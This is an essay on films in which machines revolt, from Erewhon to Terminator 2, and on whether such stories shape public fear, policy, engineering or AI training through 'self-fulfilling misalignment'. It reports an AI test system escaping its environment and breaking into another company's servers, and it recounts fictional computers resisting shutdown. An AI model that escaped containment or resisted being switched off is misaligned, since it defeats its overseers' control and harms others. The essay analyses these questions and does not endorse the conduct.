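# Films in which machines revolt and must be destroyed, and whether they shape what engineers build

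## The story of the machine that must be destroyed, and the claim made about it

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day*, a 1991 film by James Cameron, is probably the best-known of many films in which people build an advanced machine, it turns on them, and they have to destroy it. In the film, a military computer system called Skynet becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997 and starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. The heroes live in 1995 and have learned about the war from visitors from the future, so they look for Miles Dyson, the engineer whose microprocessor will make Skynet possible. Sarah Connor sets out to kill him but finds that she can't. Instead, they tell him what his work will lead to, and he helps them break into his own laboratory and blow it up, and dies there. At the end, the friendly robot is also destroyed in a vat of molten steel, because somebody could use its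 parts to build another Skynet.

Without the time travel, the plot is about people who build a machine or program for a purpose they approve of, here national defence, and give it real power, here over nuclear weapons. It does something they never intended, and when they try to stop it, it resists. Finally they destroy it, and sometimes the research behind it too, or they give up the technology altogether. A "machine-revolt plot" is any story in which a machine or program that people built turns on them or escapes their control, and they must stop or destroy it. Some films end before the machine is stopped, such as *Ex Machina*, in which the robot gets away.

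Comparisons between these films and real events became common in 2026. In July an AI system that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing got out of its test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. In *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, Kellman and Bahr (2026) reported for the Associated Press that 22 July had been nicknamed "Skynet Day", and wrote that Cameron's invention now looked more like a forecast. In September some current and former employees of AI companies publicly warned that the technology could kill everyone. topontiki.gr's *AI* (2026) retold *Terminator 2* for Greek readers alongside an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10% chance of leading to human extinction within a decade. *Cineplexity*, a programme from the American radio network NPR, devoted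 an episode to killer-AI films. One guest, Scott Detrow, said he could not believe that Cameron's old films now "feel like really important real-life warnings". His colleague Geoff Brumfiel thought the real systems were unpredictable in a way that recalled the films, but was not sure that the world was heading for *The Terminator* just yet.

Not everyone accepts the comparison. In *La apuesta de Trump por la IA inquieta a estadounidenses*, Golding quotes an angry user of the social network X who says *Terminator* has become a documentary series, and then Vishal Misra, a computing dean at Columbia University, who thinks some of the warnings are exaggerated and aimed at the wrong problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the essayist Amanda Gefter argues that such tales reveal more about the people who tell them than about the technology. She opens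 with a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television about an AI model that tricked a human worker into solving a puzzle for it, and calls his version "wildly misleading". If she is right, the machine-revolt plot can enter accounts of real experiments, and people who have never seen the films may encounter it in the news.

### Five claims that usually run together

People who say these films "shaped" AI may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

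The most common claim is that the films make the public afraid of AI. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". That is good evidence of how journalists covered the institute's work, but it doesn't show that the films frightened the public. For the claim to be true, people who watch the films would have to end up more afraid of AI than they would have been otherwise. Comparing fans with everybody else won't settle this, since anxious people may seek out frightening films, and people who love science fiction may have liked technology to begin with. A better test would randomly assign half the viewers to a machine-revolt film and half to something else, then question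 both groups, ideally weeks later. The fear would also have to be of the kind the films depict. Golding cites a University of Maryland survey in which 80% of Americans supported a federal agency to oversee new AI programs, but a person could want such an agency because of jobs or fraud, without any influence from the films.

Another claim is that the films influence governments. The usual example is *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a world war. According to WTOP News' *AI might be watching you, but here are some ways you can* (2026), President Ronald Reagan watched it the week it was released and asked military leaders how realistic it was, and early security rules for government computers followed. Surveys of the public can't test this claim. Testing it would require documents that link the screening to Reagan's question and the question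 to the rules, plus some evidence that officials were not already drafting the same rules for other reasons. Without that evidence, the story shows only that the rules came after the film.

Another idea is that films give engineers things to build. TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* is an interview with Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero, whose book *Myth-Made Machines* argues that stories about artificial beings have shaped how people talk about AI, what they expect of it and, in some cases, what they went on to make. Convincing evidence would be an invention that resembles the fictional one in details the engineering did not require, made by someone who had seen the film, with notes or letters from the time to confirm it. An interview given thirty years later is weaker evidence, because by then crediting a film makes an appealing story. For machine-revolt films, the claim also oddly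 requires the viewer to come away wanting the thing the heroes destroy.

Other people hope films do the reverse, warning engineers off dangerous work or drawing them towards making AI safe. Roberts (2026), in *James Cameron Wrote The Greatest Anti-AI Scene In Movie History*, would like to force the head of every AI company to repeatedly watch the scene in which Sarah Connor berates Dyson for his work. Nautilus' *Isaac Asimov Showed Us How to Avoid the AI Apocalypse* (2026) credits the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics (a robot may not harm people, must obey them, and must protect itself, in that order of priority) with a major part in real discussions of AI ethics, although many of Asimov's own plots turn on the laws going wrong. Supporting the claim would require researchers who left a project or took up safety work and said at the time that a story was the reason, along with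 grounds for thinking they would not have done so anyway. Cameron seems to believe that his warning failed. WTOP News quotes him as saying, "I warned you guys in 1984 and you didn't listen." The same film might attract one student to robotics and put another off it, so the two claims about engineers can both be true, and an anecdote supporting one does not refute the other.

The newest claim is that the films teach AI systems to misbehave. Most current AI assistants learn from huge collections of text that include many retellings of machine-revolt plots, and on this view the systems imitate what they find there. The News' *Anthropic paper reveals Sci-Fi's role in AI self-preservation behaviors* reports that Anthropic has made a statement of this kind about its own models. To test the claim, an experimenter could train two copies of the same system on text that differs only in its stories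 about AI, put both in the same situations, and see whether they act differently. An experimenter can come close to this comparison with a program but not with people, so the newest claim is in some ways the easiest to test.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next word (or piece of a word) and adding it to the passage. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are assistants built on language models.

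Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The developer has the model predict each next word in general text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the correct word more likely. The text can include film reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction about Skynet, as well as much serious writing by people who worry about AI.

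In post-training, the later stages of training, developers teach the model to behave as an assistant. After pretraining, a model only continues the text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward it for responses that people or other models rate highly.

Misalignment is behaviour by an AI system that goes against what its developers and users intend, such as deceiving a user or getting round a restriction. A system can be misaligned without being conscious or hating anyone. Javorsky similarly sees no malevolence at all in existing systems, despite what people imagine when they think of the Terminator.

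The newest claim has a plausible mechanism. When a model acting as an assistant reads that its operators will shut it down, it produces a likely continuation of that text. If the AI fights back in most pretraining passages about an AI facing shutdown, then fighting back is a likely continuation, unless post-training has taught the model otherwise. The hypothesis that a model misbehaves because its training text describes AI systems as misbehaving is called self-fulfilling misalignment. Even if it is correct, films might account for only a small part of the effect, because essays warning about AI describe the same behaviour.

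### Prophecies that cause their own outcome

The phrase "self-fulfilling" comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, illustrated it with an imaginary bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors. A bank never keeps all its customers' money at hand, so anyone who believes the rumour has good reason to withdraw their savings before others do. The growing queues convince more people, and within two days the bank really cannot pay. The rumour was false when it started and became true because people acted on it. Merton added that whoever spread the rumour could then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along, which he called a "reign of error".

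He thought the pattern was unique to human affairs. Predicting that a bank will fail may cause it to fail, but predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. In 1948, predictions would not have changed any machine's behaviour either. A language model is harder to classify because its behaviour depends on what people have written, including predictions about AI.

Users' expectations can also change how a chatbot behaves, without any change to the model's training. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then answered much as they had feared.

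The opposite case is a self-defeating prophecy, a prediction that fails because people heed it and prevent what it foretold. Sarah Connor is trying to make this happen. Merton mentions the idea in a footnote, where he calls it the "suicidal prophecy", and leaves it aside. It matters a great deal for films that people take as warnings, since someone who gives a warning generally hopes to be wrong.

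Proving that either thing has happened is difficult, and the sociologist Michael Biggs has set out why. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps: somebody believes that a thing has a certain quality, acts on the belief, and the action gives the thing that quality. The alternative is that the thing had the quality from the start and the belief simply followed the facts. Banks do fail because they are insolvent, and depositors who suspected as much were then just well informed. From the outside the two sequences look alike, and the question that separates them is whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. (Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misunderstand what is going on. An engineer who knowingly copies a film would fail his definition, though he fits the looser everyday sense, in which a prophecy is self-fulfilling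 whenever people, or machines, make it come true by acting on it.)

The stories helped cause the break-in at Hugging Face if the system would not have done it in a world without Skynet. Otherwise, Cameron was at best a good forecaster. The break-in would look the same in either case, so the fact that "the film came true" is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

A shared source can also make it look as if a film influenced an engineer. Bradley and Vero start their history with the golden servants that the god Hephaestus makes in Greek myth and with the Golem of Jewish legend. A screenwriter and a robotics engineer might both draw on these stories without copying each other, and the film would still come out first if films take less time to make than robots. *WarGames* raises the same difficulty. According to WTOP News, the military told Reagan that the plot was not far-fetched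 at all. If so, the computers had a real weakness that could have led to both the film and the new rules.

A self-defeating prophecy is hard to verify because, if it works, the predicted outcome never happens. Suppose a film persuaded some engineers to add a safeguard, and the safeguard prevented a disaster. The years afterwards would look just like those of a world that was never in danger. In Terminator 2, if blowing up the laboratory works, 29 August 1997 is an ordinary Friday, and the authorities who locked Sarah Connor in a psychiatric hospital for trying to prevent a war never see a war that shows she was right.

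Biggs considers experiments the strongest proof because they change the belief and leave everything else alone. In one classic design, researchers pick pupils at random, tell the teacher that these children have unusual promise, and compare them with their classmates at the end of the year. Where an experiment is impossible, researchers can sometimes follow people over time and check whether a teacher's expectations predict later results after accounting for earlier ones. He cautions that experiments tend to understate the effect of belief, because beliefs are hard to change on demand. In a study of caffeine, a third of the people who received none, and were told so, thought they had received some. An experimenter who shows a machine-revolt film to adults has a related problem, since the comparison group has probably been seeing such films since childhood. A small difference between the groups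 after one evening would therefore be weak evidence of how a lifetime of watching these films affects people.

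## What happens in the films, and how many end without technology

Most of the famous films roughly fit the usual description of AI going rogue. RTÉ's *Why do so many films show AI going rogue* calls AI breaking through its programming the most familiar trope in AI film, and DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025) makes much the same claim in its title. The fullest version of the description adds that the heroes smash the machine and humanity returns to a simpler life, which is often wrong. In several of the films the machine wins, makes peace or changes its mind, and very few leave anybody living without technology.

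### The books that came first

Artificial servants are much older than cinema. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* starts with the golden handmaidens of Hephaestus, then discusses Talos, a bronze giant who guards Crete in a Greek epic of about 300 BCE. Talos never turns on his makers. He dies after the sorceress Medea bewitches him and he grazes his ankle, his weak spot, on a rock, which drains the fluid that keeps him alive.

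The idea of giving up machines altogether owes a lot to Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand. In 1863 he wrote to a Christchurch newspaper, under a false name, that machines were evolving much as animals do and might replace people as the dominant species. He developed the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a traveller who gets into trouble for owning a watch in a country with hardly any machinery. About four centuries earlier, a professor there had convinced people with a book arguing that machines would one day replace humanity, and they compromised on destroying everything invented in the previous 271 years.

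People in *Erewhon* destroyed their machines because of a prediction, not because the machines had done anything wrong. The prediction may have been false, or destroying the machines may have kept it from coming true, and nobody in the country could tell which. Butler was at least partly joking, though he denied in a later preface that he had meant to ridicule Darwin.

E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909) has no revolt either. People live underground, each alone in a small room, and a vast Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. They come to worship it, and over the generations they forget how to repair it. When it breaks down, the people who depended on it die. One of them, Kuno, has been to the surface and seen others living there without it, and he dies believing that humanity has learned its lesson.

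The revolt plot begins with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". A factory makes artificial workers, sells them everywhere and arms some of them as soldiers, and they rise up and kill every human being except one builder. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) points out that these robots are biological and contain no machinery. Nobody stops the robots, but they can't make more of themselves because a woman at the factory has burned the formula. The play ends with two robots who have fallen in love and may be able to have children.

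Butler's people destroy machines that never rebel, Forster's machine fails without rebelling, and Čapek's robots rebel and win, so none of these stories has the plot of *Terminator 2*. Still, the idea of creations turning on their creators spread quickly. According to Osawa and colleagues, Isaac Asimov introduced his three laws of robotics partly because he disliked the habit of treating every artificial being as Frankenstein's monster.

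Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) contains the most famous renunciation of computers in science fiction, though it happens more than ten thousand years before the story opens. In a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad (many readers take the name as a nod to Samuel Butler), people destroyed all computers and thinking machines and made it a religious crime to build another. They kept other technology, including spaceships and atomic weapons, and trained some people to do the calculations that computers used to do.

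Herbert says very little about what the machines had done. One character explains that people handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, and that this let other people who owned machines enslave them. In a series of prequels that began in 2002, Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson turned the Jihad into a war against machines that themselves rule over humanity, which brought the story closer to the machine-revolt plot.

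### What happens on screen

In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), a silent film about a city where the rich live in towers and the workers underground, smashing the machines is the villain's idea. *From Mary Shelley to Netflix*, a survey of how neuroscience reaches the public, describes the inventor Rotwang building a robot with the face of Maria, whom the workers trust, in order to sow chaos. The robot talks the workers into wrecking the machine that powers the city. The pumps stop, and water floods the workers' homes, where they have left their children. The real Maria helps save the children, and the workers burn the robot at the stake. At the end, the city's master shakes hands with the foreman, and the machines are presumably repaired.

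From the late 1960s, the fight is often over whether people can switch the machine off. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. When HAL reports a fault that two astronauts cannot find, they discuss disconnecting it where it can't hear them, but it reads their lips. It kills one of them and three colleagues who are in hibernation. The survivor, David Bowman, climbs into its memory room and pulls out its modules one at a time while it begs him to stop. He then carries on to Jupiter, and nobody on Earth gives up computers.

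*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) begins with the American government handing its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain, where nobody can tamper with it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine and demands a connection to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and the governments give in too late to stop one of the two. Colossus's designer, Charles Forbin, and his colleagues then secretly try to disarm the missiles, but Colossus finds out and blows up two of them in their silos. In the last scene it announces that it will rule the world for humanity's own good, and tells Forbin that he will come to love it. He says he never will, and the film ends with the machine in charge.

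D. F. Jones, a former naval officer, wrote the 1966 novel on which the film was based and two sequels, in which stopping the machine does not make people safe. Once Colossus is out of action, Martians arrive to take half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of the population.

The military computer in *WarGames* (1983), the film that Reagan asked his generals about, also survives. A teenager who thinks he has found an unreleased computer game starts a simulated nuclear war, and the computer then tries to win by working out the launch codes for real missiles. A general wants to unplug it, but an official explains that the computers in the missile silos would take a shutdown to mean that headquarters had been destroyed, and launch. So the boy and the computer's inventor set it to play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that some games cannot be won. It then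 runs through every nuclear war it can simulate, reaches the same conclusion, and offers to play chess instead.

HAL, Colossus and Skynet all attack after people try to disconnect them or cut a connection, and in *WarGames* just trying to disconnect the computer would start the war. If viewers (or programs trained on plot summaries) learn one thing from these four stories, it is more likely to be that a powerful computer resists being switched off than that people should live without computers.

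The *Terminator* series comes closest to the usual description, but its heroes never win for long. At the end of the first film (1984), Sarah Connor crushes the killer robot in a hydraulic press. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Miles Dyson's employer has kept the remains, and his new microprocessor copies the robot's chip. Skynet therefore exists because it sent a robot back in time to protect its own existence. Cameron filmed an ending for *Terminator 2* in which an elderly Sarah sits in a park in 2029, with the war averted for good, but he left it out of the released version. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the war has only been delayed. Skynet is now software running on ordinary computers everywhere, so the heroes can't stop it by destroying a laboratory, and they sit in a bunker while the missiles launch. *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) ignores that film and lets the 1991 victory stand, but somebody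 has built a different machine, Legion, which also turns on humanity.

In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines have already won the war when the film starts. They keep most people unconscious in pods, draw energy from their bodies, and feed them a simulation of ordinary life. The third film, in 2003, ends with a treaty. A program called Smith has been copying itself over everyone in the simulation and now threatens the machines too. Neo, the hero, offers to stop it if the machines call off their attack on the last human city. By the end, Smith is gone, the machines are still running, and people who want to leave the simulation may do so. In *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), the agent Ethan Hunt fights the Entity, an AI that is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals. His team traps it inside a small storage device, and in the final scene he walks away with the device.

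| Work | What goes wrong | What happens to the machine | Do people lose or give up technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* (novel, 1872) | A professor predicts that machines will supplant people | People destroy it before any revolt | Yes, by choice |
| *The Machine Stops* (story, 1909) | People forget how to maintain the Machine that feeds them | It breaks down | Yes, and those who relied on it die |
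| *R.U.R.* (play, 1920) | Artificial workers revolt | They win | Only one person is left alive |
| *Metropolis* (1927) | A disguised robot incites workers to wreck the city's machines | Workers burn the robot | No, but the wrecking floods their homes |
| *Dune* (novel, 1965), in the background | People let machines think for them and lose their freedom | A crusade destroys all thinking machines | They give up computers and keep spaceships |
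| *2001* (1968) | A ship's computer kills most of the crew | An astronaut disconnects it | No |
| *Colossus* (1970) | A defence computer seizes control of nuclear weapons | It wins | No |
| *Logan's Run* (1976) | A computer runs a city where everyone must die at 30 | It breaks down while questioning the hero | Yes, they lose the city that kept them alive |
| *WarGames* (1983) | A military computer mistakes a game for a war | It learns that nobody can win, and stops | No |
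| *Terminator* films (1984–2019) | A defence computer starts a nuclear war | Heroes destroy robots and a laboratory, but the threat returns | Not by choice, though the war leaves survivors in ruins |
| *Matrix* trilogy (1999–2003) | Machines farm people for energy | They agree to a truce | No |
| *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–2009) | Robots revolt and almost wipe out humanity | People defeat some, ally with others and free the rest | Yes, by choice |
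| *Transcendence* (2014) | A scientist's uploaded mind spreads through the world's computers | A virus kills it | Yes, they lose electricity and the internet |
| *The Final Reckoning* (2025) | An AI takes over nuclear arsenals | The hero captures it | No |

Four of the ten films and series in this table (*Colossus*, *WarGames*, the *Matrix* trilogy and *The Final Reckoning*) end with the machine neither destroyed nor broken. *Logan's Run*, *Battlestar Galactica* and *Transcendence* leave people without most of the technology they had, and *Battlestar Galactica* is the only one in which a whole population chooses to give it up. These are famous titles that come up in arguments about AI, so the proportions can't be applied to films in general, but a description that doesn't fit so many of the famous ones is still a bad one.

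### The ones that do go back

*Logan's Run* barely counts as a revolt, since the computer seems to be doing what its builders wanted. It keeps young people in comfort under a dome and has them killed at 30. It sends Logan, a policeman, to find the refuge where runaways are thought to go, but he finds only ruins and one old man. When he returns, he says under interrogation that the refuge doesn't exist. The computer cannot reconcile this with its existing data, and its failure destroys the city. The film ends with the inhabitants outside in the sunshine, crowding round the first old person they have ever seen, and doesn't show how they will feed themselves.

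*Transcendence*, which prompted a much-quoted newspaper article by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists, depicts the loss of technology more seriously. Anti-technology extremists shoot Will Caster, an AI researcher, with a radioactive bullet. As he is dying, his wife Evelyn, also a researcher, copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The resulting program makes a fortune on the markets, builds a laboratory under a desert town, and invents microscopic machines that heal injured people but also allow it to control them. The government joins forces with the extremists. They have a virus that will destroy the program, but it will also take down the computers around the world that the program has spread to.

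Evelyn volunteers to carry the virus. *Who Makes AI?*, a University of Cambridge report by Cave, Dihal and colleagues on the scientists in AI films, summarises the ending as Evelyn sacrificing herself to shut down a "rampaging, dictatorial Will-AI". The film is more ambiguous. In her last minutes, Evelyn sees that the tiny machines are cleaning the air and water, as she had always hoped technology would, and she decides that the program really is her husband. He accepts the virus, and they die together. On this reading, people have destroyed something that was mostly helping them, out of a reasonable but perhaps mistaken fear. Almost everyone else in the world loses electricity and the internet without any say in it.

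The film opens about five years after the collapse, so the audience knows the consequences from the start. Will's friend Max walks through a Californian town where a shopkeeper uses a computer keyboard to prop open a door. He has heard that Boston has power and Denver has some telephone service. This is closer to a very long blackout than to the Stone Age, and it may not last. In the final scene Max visits the Casters' garden, where copper mesh had kept signals out, and watches a drop of water clear the oil from a puddle, which shows that some of the tiny machines still work.

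The television series *Battlestar Galactica* goes furthest. The people of twelve planets built robots called Cylons as workers and soldiers, and the Cylons rebelled. Forty years after that war, they come back and kill nearly everyone with nuclear weapons. About 50,000 people escape in a fleet of spaceships, led by an old warship that survives because its commander never let anyone network its computers. So a modest form of renunciation works from the first episode, because the crew keep their machines but choose cruder ones that the enemy can't get into.

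The complete form of this ending comes in the finale of *Battlestar Galactica*, broadcast in 2009. Some Cylons have joined the humans, and together they defeat the rest. The fleet, with fewer than 40,000 people left, reaches a green planet where early humans hunt with spears. Lee Adama, the commander's son, argues against building a city. He thinks their science has always advanced faster than their wisdom, and that if they start again with the same tools, they will build the same robots and fight the same war. The others agree with surprisingly little argument. They share out their supplies, walk off in small groups, and send the ships into the Sun. The surviving robot soldiers get their own ship and leave in peace.

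The settlers give up technology after the war with the Cylons is over. This is meant to prevent another war, but the epilogue casts doubt on whether it will. The planet turns out to be our Earth, 150,000 years ago, and the last shots show present-day New York, with footage of real robots on a shop's television screens. The settlers gained a very long delay, but they left their descendants no written record of the Cylons, so whoever builds the next robots will not have been warned. An engineer worried about the same cycle might well prefer the commander's old policy of keeping dangerous systems off the network.

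Giving up technology is nearly always outside the main plot. In *Erewhon* and *Dune* it is ancient history, in *Transcendence* it frames the film, and in *Battlestar Galactica* it takes up part of the last episode. No work in the table dwells on a society deciding to stop using its machines and then living with that decision. If films have persuaded anyone that defeating AI means going back to nature, they have done so in their last few minutes.

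### How often the machine is the villain

Nothing so far shows how common these stories are among all films about AI. Memory is a poor guide, because people mostly recall a few titles. In the interviews behind *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts mentioned *The Terminator* most often as an example, followed by HAL. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to improve the behaviour of robots, collected its titles by prompting a language model for films, series and books in which a machine behaves well or badly, then repeatedly prompting it for any it had missed. This is a sensible way to collect plots, but the list probably favours the works that people write about most.

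Any count depends on the rule for choosing films, and these rules vary widely. SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) reports that a search for "artificial intelligence" on IMDb, the online film database, produced 735 results in 2020. The article describes a book by Nadine Hammele, who kept only feature films from Europe, North America and Australia and excluded cyborgs, alien robots and other artificially created beings. Read strictly, her rule would exclude the Terminator, which is called a cyborg in the first film.

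Cave, Dihal and colleagues had the clearest rule for choosing films. They took 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them, or one in ten. They studied who builds the AI and did not sort the films by ending. Eighty-six of the films showed or mentioned the AI's makers, and nine of these 116 makers were female. In nine cases a man builds the AI to replace someone he has lost. A corporation made the AI in 32 films and a military organisation in only ten, whereas Skynet, Colossus and the computer in *WarGames* are all military projects. The best-known revolts are therefore not very typical of popular films about AI, at least in where the machine comes from.

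*How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, from the newsletter Stat Significant, gives the most direct answer. Its author trained a model to read more than 24,000 film summaries from Wikipedia, pick out those with an AI character, and judge whether it was a friend or an enemy of humanity. By this measure, AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade and is villainous about half the time, a share that has hardly changed in seventy years. Together, these figures would mean that roughly 7% of recent films have a villainous AI. The author does not report how often the model's judgements matched a human reader's, and some films don't fit either category, such as *Terminator 2*, which has one robot on each side. He also jokes that films give humanity even odds of facing an AI that wants to annihilate it, but this doesn't follow, because many villains don't want to destroy humanity.

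*The Fictional Archetypes of AI* (Peiro, Loup and Aroles, 2025) analyses synopses of 113 films, found by searching IMDb for keywords related to robots and AI. A program sorted short passages from the 565 pages of synopses into six groups by the words they share, and the researchers then named the groups. The largest, "antagonist", contains 27% of the classified passages, and the next, "support", contains 22%. These percentages measure passages rather than films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more than a film with a short one.

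The groups also fit their names only loosely. The typical words in "antagonist" include "door", "gun", "truck" and "pistol", and those in "support" include "ship", "rebel", "imperial" and "falcon". The difference seems to be between films with car chases and *Star Wars*. *RoboCop*, whose hero is a cyborg policeman, is in the antagonist group, while *Colossus*, in which a computer enslaves the world, is in a small group called "institution" because its synopsis is full of presidents and Soviets. The study is good evidence that synopses of AI films are full of fighting, but much weaker evidence about who is to blame for it.

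Two other surveys selected works for variety, so neither yields a percentage. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) covers 300 works, including nonfiction, and sorts the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. The hope for a much longer life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, the hope for a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope that AI will satisfy our desires with the fear that people will stop needing each other. Only the last pair involves an uprising, which is the fear that accompanies the hope for power over others. Osawa and colleagues asked six critics and a writer from Japan's association of science fiction authors to help select 115 fictional AIs. Their analysis produced no separate type for rebels, only human-like characters, intelligent machines, helpers such as vehicles, and infrastructure.

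The newsletter's figure of half is probably the best available guess for films, though a rough one. The claim "almost always the bad guy" looks wrong. None of these counts covers how the films end, so we don't know how often people destroy the machine, let alone give up technology.

### Why writers keep using the plot

The simplest explanation is that stories need trouble. *From Villains to Allies*, a blog article from Big Picture Film Club, argues that most important events in films are bad because conflict drives the story. That explains why AI films have an enemy, but the enemy needn't be the machine. The robots in *Star Wars* and *Interstellar* (2014) are loyal, and the trouble comes from an empire or a dying planet. The argument works better for films mainly about a machine, where the easiest conflict to write is between the machine and the people around it. Even that conflict can be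 nonviolent. In *Her* (2013), a man falls in love with his computer's operating system, and it leaves him at the end.

A film also needs an enemy that the audience can see. Software has no face and can't chase anyone, so film-makers give HAL a glowing red eye and a gentle voice, dress the Matrix's programs in dark suits, and have Skynet build a robot that looks like Arnold Schwarzenegger. Stat Significant calls the Entity in *The Final Reckoning* dull because it has a plan but no charisma, and complains that scene after scene consists of people explaining it. The film-makers seem to have had the same worry, because they supply a human villain for Tom Cruise to fight on a biplane.

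The story has to end, usually within about two hours, and that is easier if there is one thing to destroy. The characters can attack Talos's ankle, HAL's memory room or Dyson's laboratory. A real AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy, so destroying one building might achieve nothing. *Terminator 3* is unusual in showing this problem, and its heroes lose as a result.

These needs would produce much the same plot even if no screenwriter had thought hard about computers. The plot's popularity is therefore poor evidence for or against a real AI revolt, since a writer's reasons for choosing a danger have no bearing on whether it is real. Because of these needs, the films are also likely to mislead by showing a threat that has a body, announces itself, and has an off switch that somebody brave can reach.

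So few films end without technology probably for commercial reasons. A studio that hopes for a sequel wants the machine beaten but still possible to rebuild, and another Skynet could not arise in a world without computers. *Battlestar Galactica* could end with its ships flying into the Sun because the series was over. The next series in the same universe, *Caprica*, is set decades before the Cylons destroy the twelve planets.

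## Theories of how a story could change beliefs and inventions

A plot chosen mainly because it makes a good film can still change what people believe about real machines, or what they build. Researchers have proposed several ways this might happen, and they disagree about who would be affected: people who have watched many such films, people who became absorbed in one, people who can easily recall one, or people with the money and skill to build what they saw.

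### Years of viewing, or one absorbing film

Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to a kind of media moves people's picture of the world towards what it shows. The American communication researcher George Gerbner and his colleagues began tracking the content of television drama in 1967 to study how growing up with it affects people. On their theory, viewers see the same sorts of events night after night in programmes with different plots. The repetition gradually gives them a sense of what is normal, even if they don't believe any single programme, and they draw on that sense when asked about the real world. The best-known prediction is the "mean world effect". As Abdallah and Jöckel summarise it, television contains a disproportionate amount of violence, and people who watch more television are more likely to think that they live in a mean and dangerous world.

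To test this, researchers first count what appears on screen, then ask viewers questions whose answers differ between television and real life, such as what share of the workforce are police officers. The main measure, according to Simply Psychology's *Cultivation Theory*, is how much more often heavy viewers give the "television answer" than light viewers do, after allowing for other differences between them.

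This procedure is hard to apply to AI. If Stat Significant's count is right, advanced AI turns out to be an enemy in films about half the time, but nobody knows the real rate for machines that don't exist yet. A survey could show that heavy viewers are more pessimistic than light viewers, but not that they are wrong. Asking about things the films clearly exaggerate, such as how many of today's AI systems have bodies, might work better.

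Gerbner's theory was also about television as a whole. By the same count, only about 7% of recent films have a villainous AI, so someone who watches a lot of everything will see few machine revolts, and the original theory predicts hardly any effect. A later, disputed version, in which each genre cultivates its own beliefs, predicts an effect among people who watch a lot of science fiction. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) pooled 460 results from 66 samples and found stronger effects for particular types of content than for social media use in general. In television research, however, total viewing has tended to be the better predictor. Either way, the effects are small. The average in the 2023 paper was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which would explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's beliefs.

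Narrative transportation, or absorption in a story, could have an effect after a single film. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock, who developed the idea around 2000, thought that a gripping story takes up the attention and emotion people would otherwise use to argue with it. Someone who might object to a weak step in an essay about dangerous computers is instead worrying about Bowman as he crawls towards HAL's memory room. Viewers come away with beliefs that fit the story because they never examined them, and if they enjoyed the film, they may look for more like it.

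If stories change beliefs by absorbing people, the most absorbed viewers should change their minds the most, and someone who only has science fiction films on in the background should hardly change at all. The direction of the change is harder to predict. The villain in *Terminator 2* is Skynet, a military computer, but the machine on screen for most of the film protects a boy and sacrifices itself for him. An absorbed viewer might leave more afraid of military computers and fonder of robots, and these changes could cancel out in a questionnaire that measured only attitudes to "AI".

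### Examples that come easily to mind

Films might also affect people who never took them seriously. In the early 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one of their experiments, most people judged that letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of English words than as the third. These letters actually appear more often in third place, but words that start with K are much easier to think of.

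Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks films about AI work in a similar way. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he writes that *The Terminator* "is not believed, but it is cognitively available". People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date the films gave for a nuclear war, so they evidently hadn't taken them as prophecy. Yet when he asked people to imagine that somebody had built a very clever AI, some objected that this had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They sounded to him as if they were citing a war that had really happened on another planet.

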